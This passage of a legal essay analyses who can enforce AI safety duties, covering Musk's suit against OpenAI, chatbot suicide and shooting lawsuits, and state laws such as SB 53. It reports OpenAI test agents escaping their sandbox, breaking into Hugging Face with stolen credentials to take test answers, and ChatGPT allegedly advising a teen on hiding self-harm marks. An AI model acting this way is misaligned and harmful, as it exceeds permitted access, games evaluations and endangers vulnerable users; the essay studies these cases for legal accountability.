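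Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found a claim late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. So nobody decided whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached it. Musk can fairly say that he did not lose on the merits, but his lawyer understated the deadline's importance by calling it a "technical" defense, because deadlines exist to protect a company from having to unwind billions of dollars of investment that a donor watched happen.

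The deadline is still a problem for anyone trying to enforce a mission, because organizations usually drift from their purposes in small steps. A donor who sues after the first step will be told that the harm is speculative, as the *Clapper* plaintiffs were, and one who waits for proof may miss the deadline. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue instead of three. If the breach happened when OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, Bonta or his successor could still sue until March 2029.

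### The appeal

Musk immediately promised to appeal. A party normally cannot appeal until the judge has decided every claim, and his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still pending, so on May 19 he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. By August, according to Mondaq, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The press does not appear to have reported either step since. The Ninth Circuit appeal that International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* describes is from a different lawsuit, in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

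If the charity case reaches the Ninth Circuit, Musk will have trouble with the filing deadline, because appeals judges rarely overturn a trial judge's findings about what someone knew and when. His standing is mostly a question of law, which they would consider afresh, and they would have to confirm that he has Article III standing before considering the deadline. An appeal could therefore end with a ruling that donors like Musk cannot sue at all, which would be worse for other donors than the verdict.

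### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had meanwhile obtained by negotiation some of what Musk wanted from the court. OpenAI had planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. After pressure from both officials, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge and to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, on conditions that included these:

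- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions and can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.
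- OpenAI tells California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

The rule about shareholders is unusually strong because it bars OpenAI's directors from giving any weight to investors' profits when they decide whether to delay a model for safety reasons. A director who delayed a profitable model at another company would normally have to worry about investors' complaints.

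Most of the other conditions are about procedure. They allow the committee to halt a release but don't require it to. If the committee reviewed a dangerous model and allowed its release, OpenAI would still have kept its promise to give the committee that power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test, so the committee had no release to halt. The committee also oversees the safety of model development, so it could have demanded a better-sealed test environment, but a judge would find it difficult to say at what point its failure to do so broke the agreement. Abolishing the committee would be a much clearer breach.

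Bonta's version is a signed contract, the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, and the terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general. Outsiders can sometimes enforce a contract made for their benefit, and a resident might argue that the state made this one for hers. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), where companies had taken government money to create jobs for residents of a poor part of Los Angeles and had not created them. The court held that the residents could not sue. OpenAI's users have a weaker claim than those residents, because they are a far larger and vaguer group and the memorandum excludes them more plainly.

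Jennings secured her terms as conditions of a statement of no objection, so she would probably enforce them through her general authority over charities. The nonprofit can enforce some of the terms too, because they appear in the company's charter and in a contract between the two. But its directors would often be suing a company whose board they also sit on. Within a year of the restructuring, only two of the nonprofit's directors had to be people who do not sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", since it has never imposed its values on the business. That understates its legal powers, but it is a fair warning against relying on the nonprofit to use them.

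### Asking California to act

Outsiders have mostly written letters to Attorney General Bonta. In 2024 Public Citizen urged him to investigate, and argued in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* that if OpenAI no longer served its purpose, California should dissolve it and give the value of its assets to other charities. According to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked him in late May 2026 to look into OpenAI's deal to buy computing hardware from Cerebras, a chip company that lists Altman, Brockman and another OpenAI director among its investors.

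The coalition sent its Cerebras letter to the right official. Musk had no standing under California's self-dealing law, but Bonta can enforce it without a special interest. The coalition also asked whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material fact, so a significant omission would let him reopen the matter.

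Bonta did act against OpenAI that autumn, but over cybersecurity incidents. He served a subpoena about them, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The reported claims are public nuisance and unfair or deceptive business practices, the same kinds of claim that Florida and the other states have made. None of the reports mentions the charity or the 2025 terms.

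Bonta may have had good reasons to choose nuisance over a charity claim. To win on nuisance, he must show that OpenAI endangered the public, but he doesn't have to prove what its directors were thinking. OpenAI could also have answered a charity claim by replying that he had approved its structure a year earlier. But only a charity claim would have the court review the directors' own decisions, and judges in such cases can remove directors. Bonta reserved the right to bring a charity claim later.

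### Can anyone make an attorney general sue?

Musk almost certainly could not have forced California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI. A California judge can order an official to carry out a fixed duty, but whether to sue is a matter of judgment, much as it is for federal agencies under *Heckler v. Chaney*. Nearly the same rule applies to permission to sue as a relator. In *City of Campbell v. Mosk* (1961), a California appeals court refused to order the attorney general to let a city sue in his name, and it reserved such orders for extreme abuses of discretion. Musk could perhaps have asked a judge to make Bonta answer his request, but Bonta could then have refused it.

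An outsider who had lost money might try to enforce OpenAI's charity-law duties through the Unfair Competition Law, as the San Francisco nonprofits have done with nuisance law. OpenAI would reply that the legislature has listed who may enforce those duties and that the plaintiff isn't on the list.

The remaining check on the attorneys general is political. Voters elect both, but California and Delaware together have about 40 million residents, roughly 0.5 percent of the people OpenAI's charity is supposed to serve.

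Large donors can also bargain before they give. A foundation funding an AI nonprofit today could put a safety condition in a signed agreement and name another charity to receive the money if the nonprofit breaches that condition. It should also insist on yearly reports, so that it learns of a breach while it still has time to sue.

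## Garcia and Raine: proving causation after a death

Nobody disputed that Megan Garcia had suffered an injury. Her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. Matthew and Maria Raine's son Adam, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. State laws specify which relatives may sue over a death, and they normally include the parents of an unmarried teenager. Tamlyn Hunt did not get past the question of injury, but in the Garcia and Raine cases the main factual dispute is whether the defendant caused the harm.

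### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. She also sued its two founders and Google, where they had worked. Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent her, says she accused the defendants of recklessly designing a product that imitates people and of marketing it to children.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If she had ruled for the company on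 whether the app was a product or whether its output was speech, much of the case might have ended before anybody argued about causation.

Google stayed in the case because Garcia alleged that Google engineers had developed the underlying model and that Google had given Character Technologies access to its cloud infrastructure. So a company that never dealt with the victim can still be a defendant if it contributed enough to the product.

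Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Law professor Eric Goldman warned in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one could give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry. Garcia's case tested neither prediction. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

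### The chats in Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025. They accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. They are suing for their own loss and, on Adam's behalf, for the claims he could have brought himself.

Much of their evidence is Adam's chat history with ChatGPT. He mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. The chatbot sometimes referred him to crisis services but often did not. After he survived an attempt in March, it advised him on hiding the marks.

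OpenAI answered in November that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's defense also said Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him worse.

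These accounts can both be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still do harm in the other conversations.

Because the Raines claim that ChatGPT was defective, but-for causation depends on whether a safer version, for instance one that ended such conversations or alerted a parent, would have saved Adam. They don't have to prove that he would have lived if ChatGPT had never existed. The 377 flagged messages suggest that OpenAI could detect the danger and that a safer design was feasible, but the Raines must still show that this design would probably have saved him.

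Adam's earlier illness makes causation harder to prove. Suppose, with invented figures, that boys with a similar history had a 2 percent chance of dying by suicide within a year, and that an unsafe chatbot raised the chance to 3 percent. Two of every three deaths among these users would have happened anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused a particular death is one in three. A plaintiff needs a chance above one in two, which would require the chatbot to more than double the risk, to above 4 percent. But if the chats show Adam wavering and ChatGPT discouraging him from getting help, a jury could reasonably find causation whatever the average risk. The illness is not a defense in itself, because a defendant who injures an unusually vulnerable person is liable for the full result.

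A newer suit would test OpenAI's argument about earlier illness. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had no history of mental health problems, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had mentioned or discussed "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" with him 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). If his background risk was very low, even a small added risk from the chatbot could have more than doubled it. But he could still have had an illness that was never recorded.

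The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped Raine with similar ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, and the parties still disagreed over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. If the Raines lost that argument, they could still sue for negligence, but they must prove causation either way.

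### When a suicide breaks the chain

A plaintiff who proves but-for causation must still prove proximate cause. Judges traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own decision, so they did not consider the defendant's carelessness a legal cause of the death. They made exceptions when the defendant had caused an uncontrollable impulse or had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a jail or a psychiatric hospital does. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court added another exception for a defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress.

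The Raines might fit the uncontrollable-impulse exception if psychiatrists testify that the chats had overwhelmed Adam's judgment. They can also argue that OpenAI had a duty to protect him, but *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) makes that harder. In that case, a young man killed himself after pastors had counseled him, and the California Supreme Court refused to make counselors who are not therapists responsible for preventing a suicide. OpenAI can say that a chatbot has even less of a duty than a pastor. The Raines can answer that ChatGPT allegedly helped Adam kill himself, while the pastors were accused of doing too little to prevent a suicide.

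Foreseeability is the plaintiffs' best argument. Under the Restatement of Torts, another person's act does not break the chain of causation if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A locksmith who leaves a customer's door open can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. If a chatbot needs safeguards because some users are suicidal, a user's suicide is the harm those safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI's misuse defense has the same problem, since a company that forbids users to ask about suicide evidently expects some of them to ask. Garcia (2025) told the Senate that chatbot memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids," and a company that holds such a profile has trouble arguing that it could not have known of the risk.

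California has precedents on both sides. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a young man shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, and an appeals court found the suicide unforeseeable and the songs constitutionally protected. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to listeners who reached a roaming disc jockey first. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver, and the California Supreme Court held the station liable. ChatGPT seems closer to the radio station, because it responds to one person as events unfold, while a record plays the same songs to everyone.

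### When a user kills somebody else

A crime adds another person's choice to the causal chain, and the victim may never have used the product. Florida's suit and several private suits concern the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In August 2026 a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

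OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also says that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). That defense is good if ChatGPT only gave him information he could have found in a library, but much weaker if the chats show it responding to a plan. The plaintiffs rewrote their complaints, and on November 25 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them again (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

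The plaintiffs have better evidence of foreseeability in the suits over Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on February 10, 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026), OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a report.

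One plaintiff, a victim's husband, relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The patient in *Tarasoff* threatened a particular woman and made her easy to identify, so the plaintiffs need a judge to extend the duty to a threat without a named target.

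Even then, the plaintiffs must show that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. That depends on how the police, who are not parties to the case, would have responded. Suppose there was a 70 percent chance that officers would have acted on a report, and a 60 percent chance that their action would have stopped an attack eight months later. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is 42 percent, so the plaintiffs would lose. Evidence of what the local police usually did with such reports would matter more than anything in the chats.

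*OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, published by Legal Newsline, describes the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusion that she was trying to kill him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let both suits continue, partly because whether the chatbot caused the killing is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the suicide. One jury could find that ChatGPT led Soelberg to fear his mother, and another could find that he killed himself out of remorse, without the two verdicts contradicting each other.

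### Hugging Face: an agent with no user behind it

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any user asking them to. OpenAI (2026) says it was measuring its models' hacking skills on a test called ExploitGym, with some safeguards reduced. The models could install software packages only through an internal server, and they found and used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, got into its servers with stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its production database.

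Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents also entered four accounts on other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read the other two. Modal Labs, a technology company, said they had accessed its systems, according to Fortune (2026). The owner of an account that an agent only read may have no loss that a court can measure in money, while Hugging Face had to trace the intruders and secure its servers. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face reviewed more than 17,000 actions.

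But-for causation is easy to show here because OpenAI has published the chain of events. Finding the right legal claim is harder. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue, but it requires intent. No court has decided how to find intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Intent to enter a system differs from malice, but OpenAI would still cite his statement.

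Negligence requires no intent, but courts usually refuse to award purely financial losses to a plaintiff who suffered no physical injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers after a gas leak near Los Angeles. The law is unsettled on whether a compromised server counts as damaged property. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, would extend the duty of care to financial harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Ramakrishnan would also let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, would go further and treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous, like blasting with explosives, so that developers would be liable however careful they had been. Under either proposal, the plaintiff would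 still have to prove that the defendant's model caused the harm.

OpenAI's best argument on proximate cause is that nobody knew about the flaw its models used to escape. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California's argument is stronger. A company that tests whether its models can find unknown flaws should expect them to find some, and proximate cause doesn't require it to foresee which ones.

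The two sides also disagree about who noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but the complaint says the company claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face days later. If a working alarm would have ended the attack within hours, OpenAI's poor monitoring caused most of the damage, even if the escape was excusable.

### What AB 316 takes away

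California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. The section bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." They may still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow.

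If Hugging Face sued under California law, AB 316 would sort OpenAI's arguments like this:

| OpenAI's argument | Allowed under AB 316? |
|---|---|
| The agents decided to attack by themselves, so OpenAI is not responsible | No |
| No reasonable developer could have foreseen the escape | Yes |
| Another company's agent caused some of the damage | Yes |
| Hugging Face left its servers poorly protected | Yes, to reduce what OpenAI owes |

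The defenses in the first two rows are more alike than they look. "The agent chose to do it" and "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do it" are nearly the same argument, and a careful lawyer will make the second. AB 316 still matters because the second argument forces the company to discuss what it knew about its models, which makes the 80 earlier incidents relevant.

AB 316 would make little difference to the Raines' case. Adam died before it took effect, and OpenAI blames him and his circumstances rather than arguing that ChatGPT acted autonomously.

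### Several models and one attacker

Hugging Face was able to identify its intruder within a week, but a larger disaster might not leave the evidence needed to do that. Suppose a criminal shuts down a hospital network, and the victims lose $1 billion. He uses Meridian's model to find a security flaw, a rival's model to write the attack code, and an open-weight model with its safeguards removed to run the attack.

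Each developer will argue that its carelessness made no difference because the criminal could have used another model. If every developer can argue this successfully, nobody caused the harm. Courts faced a similar problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed, and they held whoever started each fire liable if that fire was a substantial factor. That reasoning applies to Meridian's model, which the criminal used. It fits less well when Meridian argues that he would have turned to a different model, because both fires actually burned but he never used the second model. A plaintiff would then have to prove what the criminal could have done without Meridian, which is hard because it depends on his skill and patience.

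The open-weight developer is even further removed from the harm. It has no logs, cannot switch the model off, and will blame whoever removed the safeguards. All the developers will also argue that the criminal chose to commit the crime, an argument that helped gun makers in *In re Firearm Cases*.

Suppose instead that he used only one model, but nobody can tell which. Meridian's model accounts for 40 percent of the relevant use, two other American models for 25 and 15 percent, and a foreign laboratory's open-weight model for 20 percent. The American developers were all careless, and the foreign laboratory is out of the court's reach.

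| Rule | What Meridian would owe |
|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | Nothing, because there is only a 40 percent chance that it was Meridian's model |
| Each careless defendant must clear itself | Probably nothing, because one possible source is missing from the case |
| Market-share liability | $400 million |
| Presumption of causation | Up to $1 billion, unless Meridian proves that another model was probably to blame |

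The second rule comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit the plaintiff. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), before the same court, a woman alleged that a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy gave her cancer decades later. About 200 companies might have made the drug, and most of them were not in court, so the judges created market-share liability instead. If the plaintiff sues makers with a substantial share of the market, each pays in proportion to its share unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. In the hospital example, the three American developers would pay $800 million between them, and the victims would bear the remaining $200 million.

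Market-share liability is a poor fit for AI. The pills in *Sindell* were made from the same formula, so each maker's share of sales was a fair measure of the harm it had done. AI models differ in what they can do and what they refuse to do. If Meridian's model refused 99 of every 100 criminal requests and a rival's refused none, dividing damages by market share would make the more careful company pay too much. New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for guns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) partly because guns are not interchangeable and their makers did not all market them in the same way.

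A presumption of causation, like the one in the EU's new product liability rules, moves the burden of proof to the developer. That would help parents like the Raines, who must otherwise explain the workings of a system that only OpenAI can inspect. It would help less when several companies are suspects, because Meridian might escape liability by showing a 60 percent chance that another company's model was used. In that case, the main benefit might be that developers would have a reason to keep logs if missing evidence counted against them. Under ordinary rules, a developer that keeps no logs is hard to sue.

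Some AI cases will not need this kind of proof. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light, without examining its software (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). The court can draw that inference because only one car is involved.

### What damages can enforce

Suits for damages do give AI companies a reason to protect people who might later sue. After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, according to Thubron, though it loosened its other mental health restrictions a month later. No judge had ordered the suicide restriction. Suits also uncover evidence. The parties in the Tumbler Ridge litigation are fighting over whether to unseal more than 4,000 pages of chats, and the publisher of The Wall Street Journal has asked the judge to open the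 records.

But the victim decides whether to sue, and may have good reasons not to. Delangue has a strong claim to an injury, and he chose to ask OpenAI for complete records of what its agents did and for computing power to build defenses, according to TechSpot. The Next Web reports that the demand was for $100 million. Garcia settled, as most plaintiffs do. A settlement can compensate a family well without clarifying what the law requires of other developers.

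Damages also come after the harm and cannot exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose only its $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $2.5 billion and the developer's by only $250 million. A company that cared only about money would skip it, even if plaintiffs could always prove causation. Damages give no incentive to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

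After smaller accidents, judges could try to close the gap by awarding punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. But the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the plaintiff's compensation would be constitutional. If Hugging Face proved a loss of $5 million, it could probably collect at most $45 million in punitive damages, less than a tenth of the developer's expected loss in the example and less than a hundredth of society's. A legislature could instead require developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer would charge more for risky tests before anything went wrong. The insurer's ability to pay would also be limited, though, since Anthropic has told its investors that a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

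## SB 53 and the RAISE Act: duties only the state may enforce

Suits for damages start after the harm, so California and New York have passed laws that apply earlier. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, legally require frontier developers to follow their own safety plans. If a developer breaks its plan, only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty.

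### What the laws require

Both laws apply to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and put most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires each of these large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model could do so by helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

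The developer must also publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any risk assessments for models it uses internally. A false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including outside testing and the security of model weights, but sets no minimum level of safety. A company can therefore limit its obligations by promising little, and it can drop a promise by publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days. Tamlyn Hunt would still have welcomed such a law, because a promise in a framework binds a developer until the developer withdraws it, while OpenAI's essay on safety did not bind the company.

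The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the first version of the RAISE Act, copies most of these duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and charges large developers for the office's cost.

Both states cut their maximum penalties before the laws were final. California reduced its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. Neither law specifies whether going a month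 without filing a required report counts as one violation or thirty.

SB 53 requires even developers with less than $500 million in revenue to report incidents, but its penalty clause does not cover them. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report, unless its agents had deceived the company to get around its monitoring. That may partly explain why California's suit over the break-in reportedly relies on other laws.

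| Law | What it requires | Most a defendant can owe | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | The attorney general; safety employees, over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The attorney general |
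| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 (frontier section), in force since October 2026 | Whistleblower protection only | $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, who can also seek an injunction |
| Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, with most duties from January 2028 | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The attorney general; employees, over retaliation |
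| California SB 243 on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026 | Suicide-prevention measures, disclosures to users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation |

Illinois lawmakers amended their AI accountability bill to state that it gives private citizens no way to sue, according to Schweikert (2026) in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

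The exception, in the last row, is State of California's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, which lets an injured user seek an injunction as well as money. Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) will impose similar duties on companion chatbots starting in January 2027 but leaves enforcement solely to the attorney general, so laws on the same subject can have different enforcers. Oddly, under California's laws, a chatbot company that injures 100,000 users by breaking SB 243 could owe them at least $100 million, while a developer that conceals a danger to the whole state would owe $1 million for each false statement.

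### The employee's claim

SB 53 does give one group a right to sue over retaliation, the employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues.

Suppose Meridian fires Priya Nair, a safety engineer, after she tells the attorney general that the company skipped a test its framework promised. Nobody would dispute that losing her job is an injury. Once Nair shows that her report probably contributed to the firing, Meridian must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. She can also get a temporary order before trial by showing reasonable cause to believe that Meridian broke the rule against retaliation, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

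Nair's suit would protect her job but wouldn't make Meridian run the test. It would also fail, at least under this section, if she had gone to a journalist. If she worked for an outside testing firm, she would have no claim under the section because the legislature removed contractors from the bill. The omission matters because, under SB 53, developers are expected to use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

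Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026) contrasts Connecticut's law with a "private right of action" in SB 53, but the only private claim SB 53 creates is for employee whistleblowers. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, so New York employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois offers the broadest protection, because its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* amends the state's Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation in good faith, not only safety staff.

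### Why leave it to the attorney general?

The usual arguments for exclusive public enforcement are consistency and restraint. One official will read a framework the same way each time, while juries in different counties might disagree about whether a company had "mitigated" a risk. An attorney general also doesn't need to earn fees by suing over trivial breaches.

Illinois had a recent reason to worry about private suits. Its biometric privacy law lets people sue for fixed damages, and in 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that White Castle had violated the law again each time an employee scanned a fingerprint. White Castle estimated that it might owe $17 billion. The next year, the legislature amended the law to allow only one recovery per person.

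Another argument for leaving enforcement to the state is specific to these laws and seems to me the strongest. The developer writes the plan, so if any resident could sue over any sentence in it, lawyers would remove the specific promises and the public would learn less.

An attorney general, however, has a limited budget and many laws to enforce. New York and Illinois partly address this by charging developers for administering the acts, but that money pays for the agency that receives the reports, not necessarily for litigation. Attorneys general also have political interests. One might go easy on a company that is building data centers in the state, and exclusive enforcement then leaves residents with no remedy. Another might single out a company that voters dislike, and exclusive enforcement gives that company little protection.

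Capture, in which a regulator comes to see things as the industry does, is the hardest of these problems to detect. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California will publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027. Outsiders can't find out that a serious breach happened, so they can't tell whether the attorney general has ignored it.

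State legislatures and Congress could let more people sue without abandoning public enforcement, though Article III leaves Congress fewer options.

### Citizen suits

The Clean Air Act lets any person sue a polluter that breaks certain limits or permit rules. The plaintiff must first give 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation in court. The notice period gives the regulator the first chance to act, which answers much of the argument for consistency.

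One such suit is now under way against an AI company. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP sued xAI over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its Colossus 2 data center. The NAACP says xAI needed air permits for the turbines. Mississippi's regulator had told the company that it didn't need them because the turbines sat on trailers and were "temporary" and "mobile".

The Justice Department joined the case in June and asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that only the government could decide whether to end such a suit. It also cited national security, because the Pentagon uses a version of xAI's Grok. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that she found no "fairly possible" reading of the act that would let the government end a citizen suit by itself. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration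 request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her as writing that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the act.

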